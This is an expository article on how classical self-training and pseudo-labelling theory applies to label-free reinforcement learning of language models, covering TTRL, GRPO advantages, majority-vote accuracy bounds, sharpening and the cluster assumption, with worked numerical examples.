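# What self-training theory predicts for reinforcement learning without labels

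## Self-training, and reinforcement learning rewarded by the model's own answers

Self-training is a machine learning method in which a model learns from labels that it, or an earlier version of it, has assigned to unlabelled data. It is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a small set of labelled examples with a large set of unlabelled ones. Engineers have used it since the 1960s, mostly for classification, or sorting inputs such as images or sentences into a fixed list of classes. Theorists have since identified conditions under which self-training provably improves a classifier, and others under which it only makes the classifier more confident in its mistakes.

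Since 2025 researchers have trained large language models in a similar way, called label-free reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to a problem without a reference answer. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then rewards the solutions that agree with the most common answer, or the ones the model produced with the most confidence. The usual alternative is a gold reward, which compares each solution with a known correct answer. If label-free reinforcement learning is enough like self-training, the older theory of self-training should predict when it works and when it goes wrong.

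### The self-training loop

Self-training begins by fitting a classifier to a few labelled examples. The classifier then predicts a class for every unlabelled example. The learning algorithm adds the most confident predictions to the training set as though they were true labels, and fits a new classifier to the enlarged set. This repeats until no unlabelled examples are left or no remaining prediction is confident enough to add. A pseudo-label is a label that comes from a model and is treated as true in training.

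Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Self-Training* that if the current classifier labeled the whole pool at once, the next one would learn to copy it and accuracy would not change. Self-training therefore uses a confidence threshold, which is hard to set. A low threshold lets in wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence score from a classifier fitted to a handful of examples. The objective in their survey adds the average error on the true labels to a weighted average error on the pseudo-labels, so the true labels keep influencing the classifier in every round. Nothing in a reward computed from the model's own answers plays that role.

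*Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) is an early analysis of self-training. It studies a machine that has to detect a fixed but unknown pattern that appears at random. The machine converges to the best possible detector if a teacher tells it when the pattern was present. When it learns from its own output instead, a permanent bias keeps it from converging to the best detector, though in any practical case it performs almost as well.

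In 1995 David Yarowsky used the self-training loop to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, starting from a few seed examples. Lee's 2013 paper *Pseudo-Label* made the term common, and *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits it with bringing the technique to deep learning for images. For each unlabelled image, Lee's method takes the class with the highest predicted probability and trains on it as if it were correct, alongside the labelled images. Lee also pointed out that this is in effect entropy regularisation. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and entropy regularisation trains a model to be more confident by penalising high entropy in its predictions.

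### One step of GRPO

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. A rollout is one complete response sampled this way. Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters to make rollouts with a high reward more probable. They need a baseline for what counts as high, since on an easy problem nearly every rollout earns the reward.

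Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the baseline from the rollouts themselves. The algorithm samples *n* responses to the same prompt, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, write the contribution of one prompt *x* to the update as

$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{r_j-\bar r}{s}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)$$

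Here $r_j$ is the reward of rollout $y_j$, $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the group and $s$ its standard deviation. The term $\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that rollout, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise it. The fraction in front is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm adds up these contributions over a batch of prompts and takes a single step. (The full method also clips large changes, which matters only once the model has moved away from the version that produced the rollouts.)

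Nothing in the formula depends on where the rewards come from. Replace gold rewards with home-made ones and the machinery runs exactly as before.

### TTRL on a single problem

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). It is called "test-time" because it trains a model on the problems it will later be tested on, without their answers. For example, a model might generate eight rollouts for the prompt "Work out 17 × 24 − 9 × 12", whose answer is 300.

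Five of the eight solutions end in 300. Two make a mistake in the first multiplication and end in 290. One works from left to right, ignoring the order of operations, and ends in 4,788. A small program extracts and counts the final answers, and 300 wins with five votes. The majority-vote reward is 1 for each rollout that ends in the winning answer and 0 for the rest. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, which gives the five majority rollouts an advantage of +0.77 each and the three others −1.29. After the update, the model is a little more likely to write solutions like the majority's five and less likely to write ones like the other three. The majority happened to be right, so a gold reward would have produced the same update.

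Now suppose the model often makes the multiplication slip, and four rollouts end in 290, three in the correct answer, 300, and one in 4,788. The vote settles on 290, so the four rollouts ending in 290 get an advantage of +1 and the three correct ones get −1. If this repeats, the share of 290 can grow from round to round, a cycle that *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the method's basic failure. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of such a vote. The model might give 290 most often however many rollouts are sampled, in which case its population majority is wrong. Or 300 might be its most common answer in the long run, and these eight draws happened to favor 290. Sampling more rollouts makes the second kind of error less likely but doesn't correct a wrong population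 majority.

On hard problems, a model's wrong answers often differ from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 300, and the model's eight answers include it once, 290 twice, and five other wrong answers once each. The pseudo-label is wrong again, but five of the eight rewards match the gold rewards, because the five other wrong answers still get 0. Zuo and colleagues rely heavily on this to explain TTRL's success. Before training, the most frequent answer of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B made up only 16.6 per cent of its answers on AIME 2024, a set of hard American competition problems. The pseudo-labels' accuracy was mostly between 20 and 50 per cent, but 92 per cent of the individual rewards were right at the start.

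The 92 per cent figure overstates how well the method works. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so in the scattered example the two rollouts that answered 290 each get an advantage of +1.73, while the only correct rollout gets −0.58, the same as each of the other wrong answers. Training on this prompt still pushes the model towards a wrong answer, so any improvement on such a problem has to come from training on other problems.

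When all eight rollouts agree, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. So if all eight give the same wrong answer, that prompt neither reinforces the error further nor corrects it.

In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues drew 64 rollouts per problem for the vote and used 32 of them for the update to save computation. They trained each model repeatedly on its test set, for 10 episodes on the largest mathematics set and 80 on AIME, and took new votes as the model changed.

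### Three ways to count accuracy

Papers in this area report three different accuracies, and the differences matter for nearly every claim about label-free training. *Single-sample accuracy*, which papers call pass@1 or avg@k, is the chance that one rollout is correct, usually estimated as an average over several. *Majority accuracy*, written maj@k, is the share of problems on which the most frequent of *k* answers is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of *k* rollouts is correct. In the example with four votes for 290 and three for 300, the model's single-sample accuracy is 37.5 per cent, its majority accuracy is zero and its pass@8 is 100 per cent.

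The main TTRL result contradicts the natural guess that a majority-vote reward can only make the model give its old majority answer every time. If that were all training did, single-sample accuracy would rise only to the old majority accuracy, and majority accuracy would stay the same. The chance of at least one correct answer in *k* samples would fall, because the model would no longer give the minority answers, some of which are correct.

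### What TTRL achieved

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an open model with 7 billion parameters that Alibaba built for such problems. TTRL raised the model's majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples on MATH-500 from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent, according to figures that Wilson and colleagues cite from the original paper's plots. In Zuo and colleagues' main results, single-sample accuracy rose from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent, so one answer from the trained model is much more accurate than a vote among 64 answers from the untrained one. Single-sample accuracy also rose on AIME 2024, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent, but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

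The model also improved on benchmarks other than the one it had trained on, which suggests that the gains transferred between problems and that it had not merely settled on fixed answers to particular questions.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model in the same family, on each level separately. Before training, it solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest problems and 22.3 per cent of the hardest, a surprisingly small difference, and used about 2,300 tokens on an average easy problem, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2 per cent of the easiest, using about 620 tokens each, and 39.2 per cent of the hardest. Since the untrained model wrote such long answers to easy problems and still failed about three in four, it was probably rambling or not stating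 its answer in the expected form. Correcting these faults may account for a good part of the headline gain.

Results also depend on the choice of model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that data contamination, meaning test problems already seen in training, makes reinforcement-learning results on the Qwen2.5 family unreliable, and that methods with self-generated rewards fail to transfer to other families such as Meta's Llama. The second claim is too strong for TTRL. Zuo and colleagues found that it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on MATH-500, and *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 40.8 to 51.0. These gains are much smaller than the 37 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the most-quoted result is a poor guide to what a typical model gains. The TTRL conference poster lists 14 models between 1.5 and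 32 billion parameters, most of them at the lower end.

### Agreement and confidence

TTRL is one member of a large group of methods, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort into two families. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

Agreement rewards compare several rollouts. The simplest is a majority vote. Some variants also take a vote over rollouts from a paraphrase of the problem, while others group answers by meaning and reward each rollout in proportion to the size of its group. All of them assume that answers that recur are more often correct. They also need a way to decide whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

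Confidence rewards are computed from the probabilities within a single rollout. One version, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the response. Another is the negative of the average entropy. A third is the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every added token and so favours short responses. These rewards need no extracted answer and no vote, but using them assumes that confidence goes with correctness. He and colleagues trace them to entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels in earlier literature, the same link that Lee had drawn. In their experiments, both families improved models at first and later made them worse, a pattern known as collapse.

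### Old terms and new

For the majority-vote reward the correspondence with classical self-training runs as follows.

| Self-training of a classifier | Label-free reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Input, such as an image | Prompt |
| Class | Final answer |
| Seed labels | Pretraining, and any later training on human data |
| Classifier's predicted class | Most frequent answer among the rollouts |
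| Confidence in the prediction | Share of the vote |
| Confidence threshold | None in TTRL; some variants filter prompts by vote share |
| Fitting a new classifier | One or more gradient steps |

Filtering by vote share weakens the comparison with self-training. A classical threshold keeps the examples with the highest confidence, whereas the variant of Bai and colleagues keeps a prompt only if the winning answer has between 12.5 and 87.5 per cent of the vote, so it discards the most confident cases. In GRPO this loses little training signal, since a near-unanimous group has few dissenting rollouts to learn from.

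The set of possible answers is also open. A classifier chooses from a fixed list, whereas a language model can answer an arithmetic problem with any number. Its wrong answers may be scattered, which lets the correct answer win with a small share of the vote, or many of them may be the same mistake. A class also means much less when it consists of problems with the same answer. Photographs of dogs resemble each other, but two problems whose answer is 42 may have nothing else in common. Any theorem that relies on members of a class lying close together must therefore be reinterpreted before it can apply.

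Self-training and TTRL also differ in when they assign labels. In the loop that Amini and colleagues describe, an example leaves the unlabelled pool once it has a pseudo-label. TTRL takes a new vote each time a problem comes up, using the current model. Training on other problems can therefore correct a wrong label by improving the model, but a right label can also be lost. Zuo and colleagues saw labels improve on AMC, another competition set, where the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose during training along with its single-sample accuracy, so the model was learning from increasingly accurate labels.

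The analogy with self-training is weakest in what the model learns from. A classifier learns from an input and a class label, whereas GRPO adjusts the probability of every token in a response that may be thousands of tokens long. It makes responses that match the majority answer more likely and the others less likely. If a response reaches a wrong majority answer through nine sound steps and one mistake, the update reinforces all ten steps. A response can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning and receive the full reward. Because the pseudo-label covers only the final answer, label accuracy, which most of the classical theorems bound, doesn't fully describe what the model is taught.

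## When a majority vote is a better label than a single answer

The oldest condition on self-training is that the first labels must be right more often than wrong. In label-free reinforcement learning, a majority vote supplies the labels, so the outcome depends on how accurate the vote is compared with a single answer and on how training on the winning answer changes the model.

### Voting between two answers

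Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each rollout gives the correct one with probability *p*. The Marquis de Condorcet studied this case in 1785, with jurors in place of rollouts. Take an odd number of votes, *n* = 2*k* + 1, and add two more. The new votes can change the result only if the first *n* were split as evenly as possible. If the correct answer was one vote ahead, it loses when both new votes are wrong. If it was one vote behind, it wins when both are right. The difference between those two probabilities is the change in the vote's accuracy $P_n$:

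$$P_{n+2}-P_n=\binom{2k+1}{k}\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^{k+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative. Each extra pair of votes therefore makes the result more accurate if *p* is above one half, with accuracy approaching 100 per cent, and less accurate if *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.6, the vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time with three rollouts, 68.3 per cent with five and 87.9 per cent with 33. At *p* = 0.4, a vote among 33 rollouts is right only 12.1 per cent of the time, so a single rollout, which is right 40 per cent of the time, is a much better label.

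Rollouts are independent because each is a fresh draw from the same distribution. This avoids the usual objection to Condorcet's theorem, which is that real jurors hear the same misleading testimony and so aren't independent. If the model has a misconception about the question, the effect is a low *p*, the probability that a single rollout is correct.

The condition has to hold for each question, and a model with high average accuracy can still fail it on many of them. A model might always be right on half its questions and be right 40 per cent of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 70 per cent, but a large vote gets only the first half right, so voting lowers its accuracy to 50 per cent. Another model might have *p* = 0.6 on 70 per cent of questions and *p* = 0.4 on the rest. Its average accuracy is 54 per cent, and a large vote raises that to 70 per cent.

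### Voting among many answers

When a question can have any number as its answer, the correct answer doesn't need half the votes, only more than any single wrong answer. What the field calls a majority is often a small plurality. He et al. tracked four problems from MATH-500 with 1,024 rollouts each, and the winning answers started with between 6.6 and 15.1 per cent of the vote.

So the old condition is too strict for a model whose mistakes are scattered. But voting doesn't help when many of the mistakes are the same. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 40 per cent, the correct answer has 35 per cent, and the remaining 25 per cent is spread thinly over other answers. A single rollout is right 35 per cent of the time, a vote among 64 rollouts about 32 per cent, and a vote among 1,000 about 3 per cent.

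A general version of the theorem comes from Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, who build on earlier work by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan. Let *u* be the probability of the correct answer, *v* that of the most common wrong one, *m* the number of possible answers and *b* the number of rollouts. If *u* is larger than *v*, then

$$\Pr(\text{vote is wrong})\;\le\;(m-1)\,\bigl(1-(\sqrt{u}-\sqrt{v})^2\bigr)^{b}$$

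The proof compares the correct answer with one rival at a time. Each rollout adds one to the rival's lead with probability *v*, subtracts one with probability *u*, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The rival can win only if its final lead is zero or more. For any positive *t*, the probability of that is at most the expected value of $e^{t\cdot\text{lead}}$, which equals $(1-u-v+ve^{t}+ue^{-t})^b$. This is smallest at $e^t=\sqrt{u/v}$, where it equals the bracket in the formula raised to the power *b*. Summing over all *m* − 1 rivals gives the bound. If a wrong answer is the most common, the same argument with the roles swapped shows that the correct answer's chance of winning falls exponentially in *b*.

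The correct answer's chance of winning the vote falls slowly with more rollouts when the two leading answers are close in probability. If the wrong answer has a probability of 40 per cent and the correct one 35 per cent, the bracketed term is 0.998, which explains why the correct answer still wins almost a third of majority votes taken over 64 rollouts.

Li and Long also measured how often the vote goes wrong. With nine rollouts per problem on MATH-500, a wrong answer won the vote on 28.4 per cent of problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6 per cent of problems. In the remaining failures, it never appeared. The experiment limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which probably cut some solutions short, so these rates may be higher than they would be without the limit. For the Qwen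 model, a vote over nine answers was more accurate than a single answer by a statistically significant margin on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For gpt-4.1-mini, the difference was not statistically significant.

### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

In November 2026 *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* turned the distinction between a wrong population majority and an unlucky sample into a formula for questions with two answers. Let *B* be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *V* be the probability that the vote among *m* rollouts differs from the population majority. The probability *U* of a wrong label is then

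$$U=B+(1-2B)\,V,\qquad V\le \exp\!\bigl(-2m\,(p-\tfrac12)^2\bigr)$$

If the population majority is right, *U* equals *V* and falls exponentially as *m* grows. If it is wrong, *U* equals 1 − *V*, and more rollouts make a wrong label more likely. Sampling variation then helps, because a vote over few rollouts sometimes picks the right answer by chance.

The bound gives the right trend but is far from the exact error. For 33 rollouts at *p* = 0.6, it limits the error to 51.7 per cent, but the exact binomial value is 12.1 per cent. For the same number at *p* = 0.4, it guarantees an error of at least 48.3 per cent, but the exact value is 87.9 per cent. Guaranteeing an error below 5 per cent at *p* = 0.6 takes 150 rollouts under this bound, though about 65 are enough. The bound of Li and Long is hardly better, at 51.0 per cent for 33 rollouts at *p* = 0.6. Both bounds describe how fast the error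 eventually shrinks, but they leave out a factor that makes it much smaller at ordinary numbers of rollouts.

Averaged over many prompts, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of prompts with a wrong population majority. Neither more rollouts nor more prompts reduce that share, which remains as a separate term in the paper's bound on the trained model's true loss. In the paper's experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had steadier labels and training on AMC with 64 rollouts than with 16, as the formula predicts. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is the same size, began training on AIME 2025 at 0.8 per cent accuracy, and almost all its labels were wrong throughout. The winning answer's average share of the vote still rose towards 100 per cent, and accuracy ended at zero.

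Vote counts alone can't distinguish this from a model that is learning, because a wrong answer can win by as wide a margin as a right one. The remedy in the same paper reweights training pairs by vote share, so it corrects only for sampling variation.

### Training multiplies the odds

So far the model has stayed fixed. To find out what happens when it trains on the winner, He and colleagues start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which balances the reward against the distance from a reference model:

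$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives response *y*, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ over the model's responses. The coefficient *β* sets how much a given distance costs. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ must be the same for every response. Hence

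$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The majority-vote reward is 1 or 0. Every response with the winning answer is therefore multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, every other response by 1, and then all of them are scaled down to add up to one. The scaling cancels in the odds. If *q* is the total probability of the winning answer, the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{q^*}{1-q^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

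Now let the optimum become the reference for another round with the same winner. At *β* = 1 each round multiplies the odds by 2.72. The example with a wrong answer at 40 per cent and the correct one at 35 develops like this:

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

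The correct answer's probability shrinks by the same factor as those of the other trailing answers, although it started only five points behind the leader. A smaller *β* makes this happen much faster. At *β* = 0.1, a single round would raise the leader from 40 per cent to 99.99 per cent.

The repeated multiplication depends on resetting the reference. *SIMIT* (2026), which applies test-time training to models that handle images and text, analyses the case where the reference stays at the original model. The first round is the same, but later rounds return the same distribution. The wrong answer in the table would stay at 64 per cent and the correct one at 21, however long training continued. A fixed reference suppresses a correct minority answer without eliminating it, provided that *β* stays constant and the algorithm doesn't rescale the rewards.

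### The convergence theorem and its rate

He et al. turn the odds calculation into a theorem about repeated training on one prompt. The theorem assumes that the majority answer is the same in every round and that its probability *q* strictly increases. Under these assumptions, *q* converges geometrically to 1, with 1 − *q* shrinking by the factor $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. In the limit, the model gives only the initial majority answer. Its wording and reasoning still vary, in the same proportions as among the reference model's responses with that answer.

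These assumptions don't imply the conclusion. A probability that goes from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475 and 0.4875 increases at every step and never passes 0.5. The proof in the paper's appendix quietly replaces strict increase with something stronger: every update has to cover at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to that round's optimum. With this assumption *q* does converge to 1. The rate is a different matter, because label-free training takes one gradient step per vote and doesn't go all the way to the optimum. Near the end, the guaranteed factor per step is about

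$$1-\eta_{\min}\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})$$

This equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only if $\eta_{\min}=1$, that is, if every update reaches the optimum. At *β* = 1, a full update eventually removes 63 per cent of the remaining gap. An update that covers a hundredth of the distance removes 0.6 per cent, so halving the gap takes about 110 steps. The appendix also states the factor as an upper bound that holds throughout, which is wrong because the gap shrinks more slowly before the limit. In the table it falls from 60 to 36 per cent in the first round, a factor of 0.59, compared with the theorem's 0.37. The error affects how fast training converges but not the point it converges to.

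GRPO probably does not meet even the stronger assumption. A unanimous group produces no update. Once the winning answer has 98 per cent of the probability, 85 per cent of groups of eight are unanimous, and this proportion rises as the answer's probability increases. With a constant step size, an average step should therefore close a smaller and smaller fraction of the gap.

The measurements look better than this suggests. On the four problems with 1,024 rollouts, which the researchers trained one at a time, the leading answer's share rose at each of the first ten steps and reached between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent after 50 steps. Over the last 25 steps, the gap shrank by an average of roughly 6 to 12 per cent per step. This decline is close to geometric, but its rate has to be measured because *β* alone doesn't determine it. The large number of rollouts helped because even a very small minority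 still appeared in the sample.

It also made the first assumption easy to satisfy. The majority answer never changed on these problems, but the paper's main experiments use eight rollouts, and a vote among eight is much noisier. *PowerFlow* (2026) avoids this noise by replacing the sampled vote with its average result over all possible samples. The most probable answer wins the vote most often, so it has the highest average reward, and its probability rises relative to every other answer's in every round. The model then converges to the answer that was most probable at the start, as long as there was only one such answer, each round reaches the optimum and the reference is reset.

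Real training uses sampled votes, so when two answers are nearly tied, chance in the early votes can decide which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, simulated a ten-option question with two close leaders and groups of eight votes. In 30 per cent of runs, the runner-up ended up with nearly all the probability. Under their formula, this is less likely when the initial gap is wide or the learning steps are small. They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single token. Once an answer had reached 95 per cent, no other answer overtook it on any of the 1,792 questions they kept training on. Assuming a stable majority is therefore reasonable when one answer leads clearly or late in training, but unreliable when the leading answers are close at the start.

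Another experiment by He and colleagues tested whether a model can reach the optimum. They drew eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the rewards from that one vote, and made 1,024 small updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero. The theorem doesn't predict this drop in accuracy because it treats each prompt as if it had its own model, whereas a real update changes parameters that all prompts share.

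### Twenty-five problems trained one at a time

If training only strengthens existing preferences, it should rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one on the same problem. He et al. tested this on 25 random problems from MATH-500. For each problem, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on that problem alone for 100 epochs, with eight rollouts at a time. They tracked the model's greedy answer, which it generates by choosing the most probable token at every position.

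Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on three of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model put more probability on the answer it had favored at the start.

However, the test used a confidence reward, the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, rather than a majority vote. The researchers argue that any reward that rises with the model's own probability for a response produces the same rich-get-richer effect, but they only sketch a proof. The test also covered only one small model and 25 problems, which is limited evidence for a general claim.

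The three changes are less of an exception than they seem. On the two problems the model learned to solve, the highest-reward rollout was usually correct even while the greedy answer was still wrong. Greedy decoding can miss a more probable response if that response starts with slightly less probable tokens. Training made the highest-reward response more probable, and eventually the greedy answer matched it. On the problem that went wrong, the highest-reward rollout alternated between correct and incorrect.

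If training only strengthens a model's initial favourite answers, its accuracy can't rise above that of the original majority vote, yet Zuo and colleagues' model exceeded that limit on MATH-500. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracks individual problems. After training on its own pseudo-labels, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90 per cent of the MATH-500 problems that its initial vote had got right, and some that the vote had got wrong. The theorem doesn't account for the new correct answers, which must come from training on other prompts.

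### Sharpening towards the most probable response

Strengthening a model's existing preferences is called sharpening, and *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) develops its theory. Training on a model's own output adds no information, so it is unclear why it should help. The paper's explanation is that a model can contain knowledge that takes a lot of computation to extract. Computing the probability of a finished response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient general method is known. Training can do part of that search in advance and store the result in the parameters.

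In this theory, improvement means sharpening. Let $y^*(x)$ be the most probable response to prompt *x* under the original model. A new model is (*ε*, *δ*)-sharpened if it gives $y^*(x)$ a probability of at least 1 − *δ* on all but a fraction *ε* of prompts. The definition doesn't require $y^*(x)$ to be correct, so if the original model's most probable response is always wrong, a perfectly sharpened model would never answer correctly.

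How hard sharpening is depends on how often the original model produces its most probable response. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by that response's probability:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

A probability of one in a hundred on every prompt gives a coefficient of 100. Because the coefficient is an average, a few prompts with very low probabilities can make it much larger. If the probability is one half on 99 per cent of prompts and one in a million on the rest, the coefficient is about 10,000. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$. One simple method nearly matches this bound. For each prompt, it draws on the order of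 $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\varepsilon$ responses, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to imitate it.

A majority vote requires much less than good coverage in this sense, which concerns complete responses. A final answer with 40 per cent of the probability may be spread over an enormous number of solutions, each very unlikely. A few dozen rollouts would reveal the answer, but not the single most probable response. The researchers also prove relaxed versions of their results, which need far less coverage because they count any response whose log-probability is close enough to the maximum.

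Reinforcement learning can also sharpen with the log-probability under the original model as the reward. The optimum is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$, by the formula from the previous derivation. This reward separates close responses less than the majority-vote reward does. For two responses with probabilities of 40 and 35 per cent and *β* = 1, the log-probability reward raises the ratio between them from 1.14 to 1.31, while a reward of 1 for the leader and 0 for the other raises it to 3.11. Separating close responses therefore takes more samples. If the most probable response is more probable than any other by a factor of at least 1 + *γ*, the number of samples in the guarantee grows as 1/*γ*². Imitating the most probable sample avoids this dependence on *γ*, because even a tiny difference in probability determines which sample to imitate. But reinforcement learning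 can explore by trying responses that the original model rarely gives, and for suitably structured classes of models this removes the dependence on coverage.

All of this improves answers only if probable responses tend to be correct, which the theory assumes and experiments have to test. On MATH, a large set of competition problems, Huang and colleagues found that correct responses from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. They also drew 50 responses per prompt from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often beat greedy decoding, and for a subset of the models and tasks, training on the selected responses improved the model itself.

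## The cluster assumption and confidence as a reward

The usual reason to expect a classifier's probable answers to be correct is the cluster assumption, which holds that inputs in the same dense region of the data share a label. Amini and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a large group rarely mixes classes, though one class may fill several groups. Low-density separation is the same assumption applied to the boundary between classes. If each cluster belongs to a single class, the boundary must run through the sparse regions between clusters. Confident predictions, which lie far from the boundary, are then usually right, and most mistakes lie close to it.

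### Two clusters on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers that form two equally large, bell-shaped clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1. Class A is centred on 0 and class B on 6. The learner has one labelled example of each class, an A at 2 and a B at 7.5, and assigns every input to the class whose average is nearer. The boundary is therefore at 4.75, and the learner mislabels about a tenth of class B, for an overall error of 5.3 per cent.

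Self-training now labels all the unlabelled numbers by this rule, computes each class's average from them, and moves the boundary halfway between the new averages. (Labelling the whole pool at once works here because a rule with only two averages can't reproduce its old labels exactly.) The boundary moves to 3.31 in the first round and 3.01 in the second. The boundary now lies in the gap between the clusters, and the error is about 0.1 per cent.

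If the numbers stay the same but the true classes divide at 6, through the middle of the right cluster, both labelled examples are still correct, but the first boundary misclassifies 19.7 per cent of inputs. Self-training moves the boundary through the same steps to the same place, and the error rises to 25 per cent. In both cases fewer inputs end up near the boundary, so the classifier becomes more confident. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the added confidence is justified.

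The point of lowest density can be the wrong place for the boundary even when each class has its own cluster. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, give an example with one narrow cluster centred on 0 and another, twice as wide, centred on 4. The best boundary is at about 1.7, where the two clusters' density curves cross, but the overall density is lowest at about 2.4. They report errors of 0.17 and 0.21, which are sums of the two classes' error rates. If the classes are of equal size, the overall error is half as large, 8.5 per cent for the best boundary and 10.7 per cent for the low-density one. In their most extreme example, the low-density boundary has twice the error of the best one. If two clusters of equal width are close enough together, they merge into a single peak, and the best boundary is at its densest point.

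### How much unlabelled data can help

Ben-David and colleagues also asked how many fewer labelled examples a learner needs if it knows the input distribution perfectly, which is more than any finite set of unlabelled examples could provide. They proved that, for simple classes of rules on a line and a smooth distribution, this knowledge reduces the number needed by at most a constant factor, such as two.

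Learning a single threshold shows how a factor of two can arise. From the labelled examples, a learner knows only that the true threshold lies somewhere in the interval between the highest known A and the lowest known B. A learner that knows the distribution can place its threshold so that half the interval's probability lies on each side, which limits its error to half of that probability. A learner without this knowledge might place it so that nearly all the probability lies on one side, and its error could then be nearly twice as large. Both learners still need more labels to locate the true threshold within the interval.

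Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that a similar limit holds for every class of rules. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* later presented a result pointing the other way. In 2019, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues wrote in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that the conditions for an improvement were still not fully understood. This dispute doesn't affect the example of the two clusters, because without an assumption that links clusters to labels, the same inputs are compatible with either set of classes.

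When that link does exist, the benefit depends on how easily the clusters can be told apart. *Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) compares the gap between clusters with the typical distance between neighbouring examples. In a *d*-dimensional cube of side 1, that distance is roughly $n^{-1/d}$ for *n* labelled examples and $m^{-1/d}$ for *m* unlabelled ones. If the gap is wider than $n^{-1/d}$, the labelled examples are enough to detect it. If it is narrower than $m^{-1/d}$, even the unlabelled examples are not enough. Between these two distances, using unlabelled data lowers the error faster than any supervised method can guarantee.

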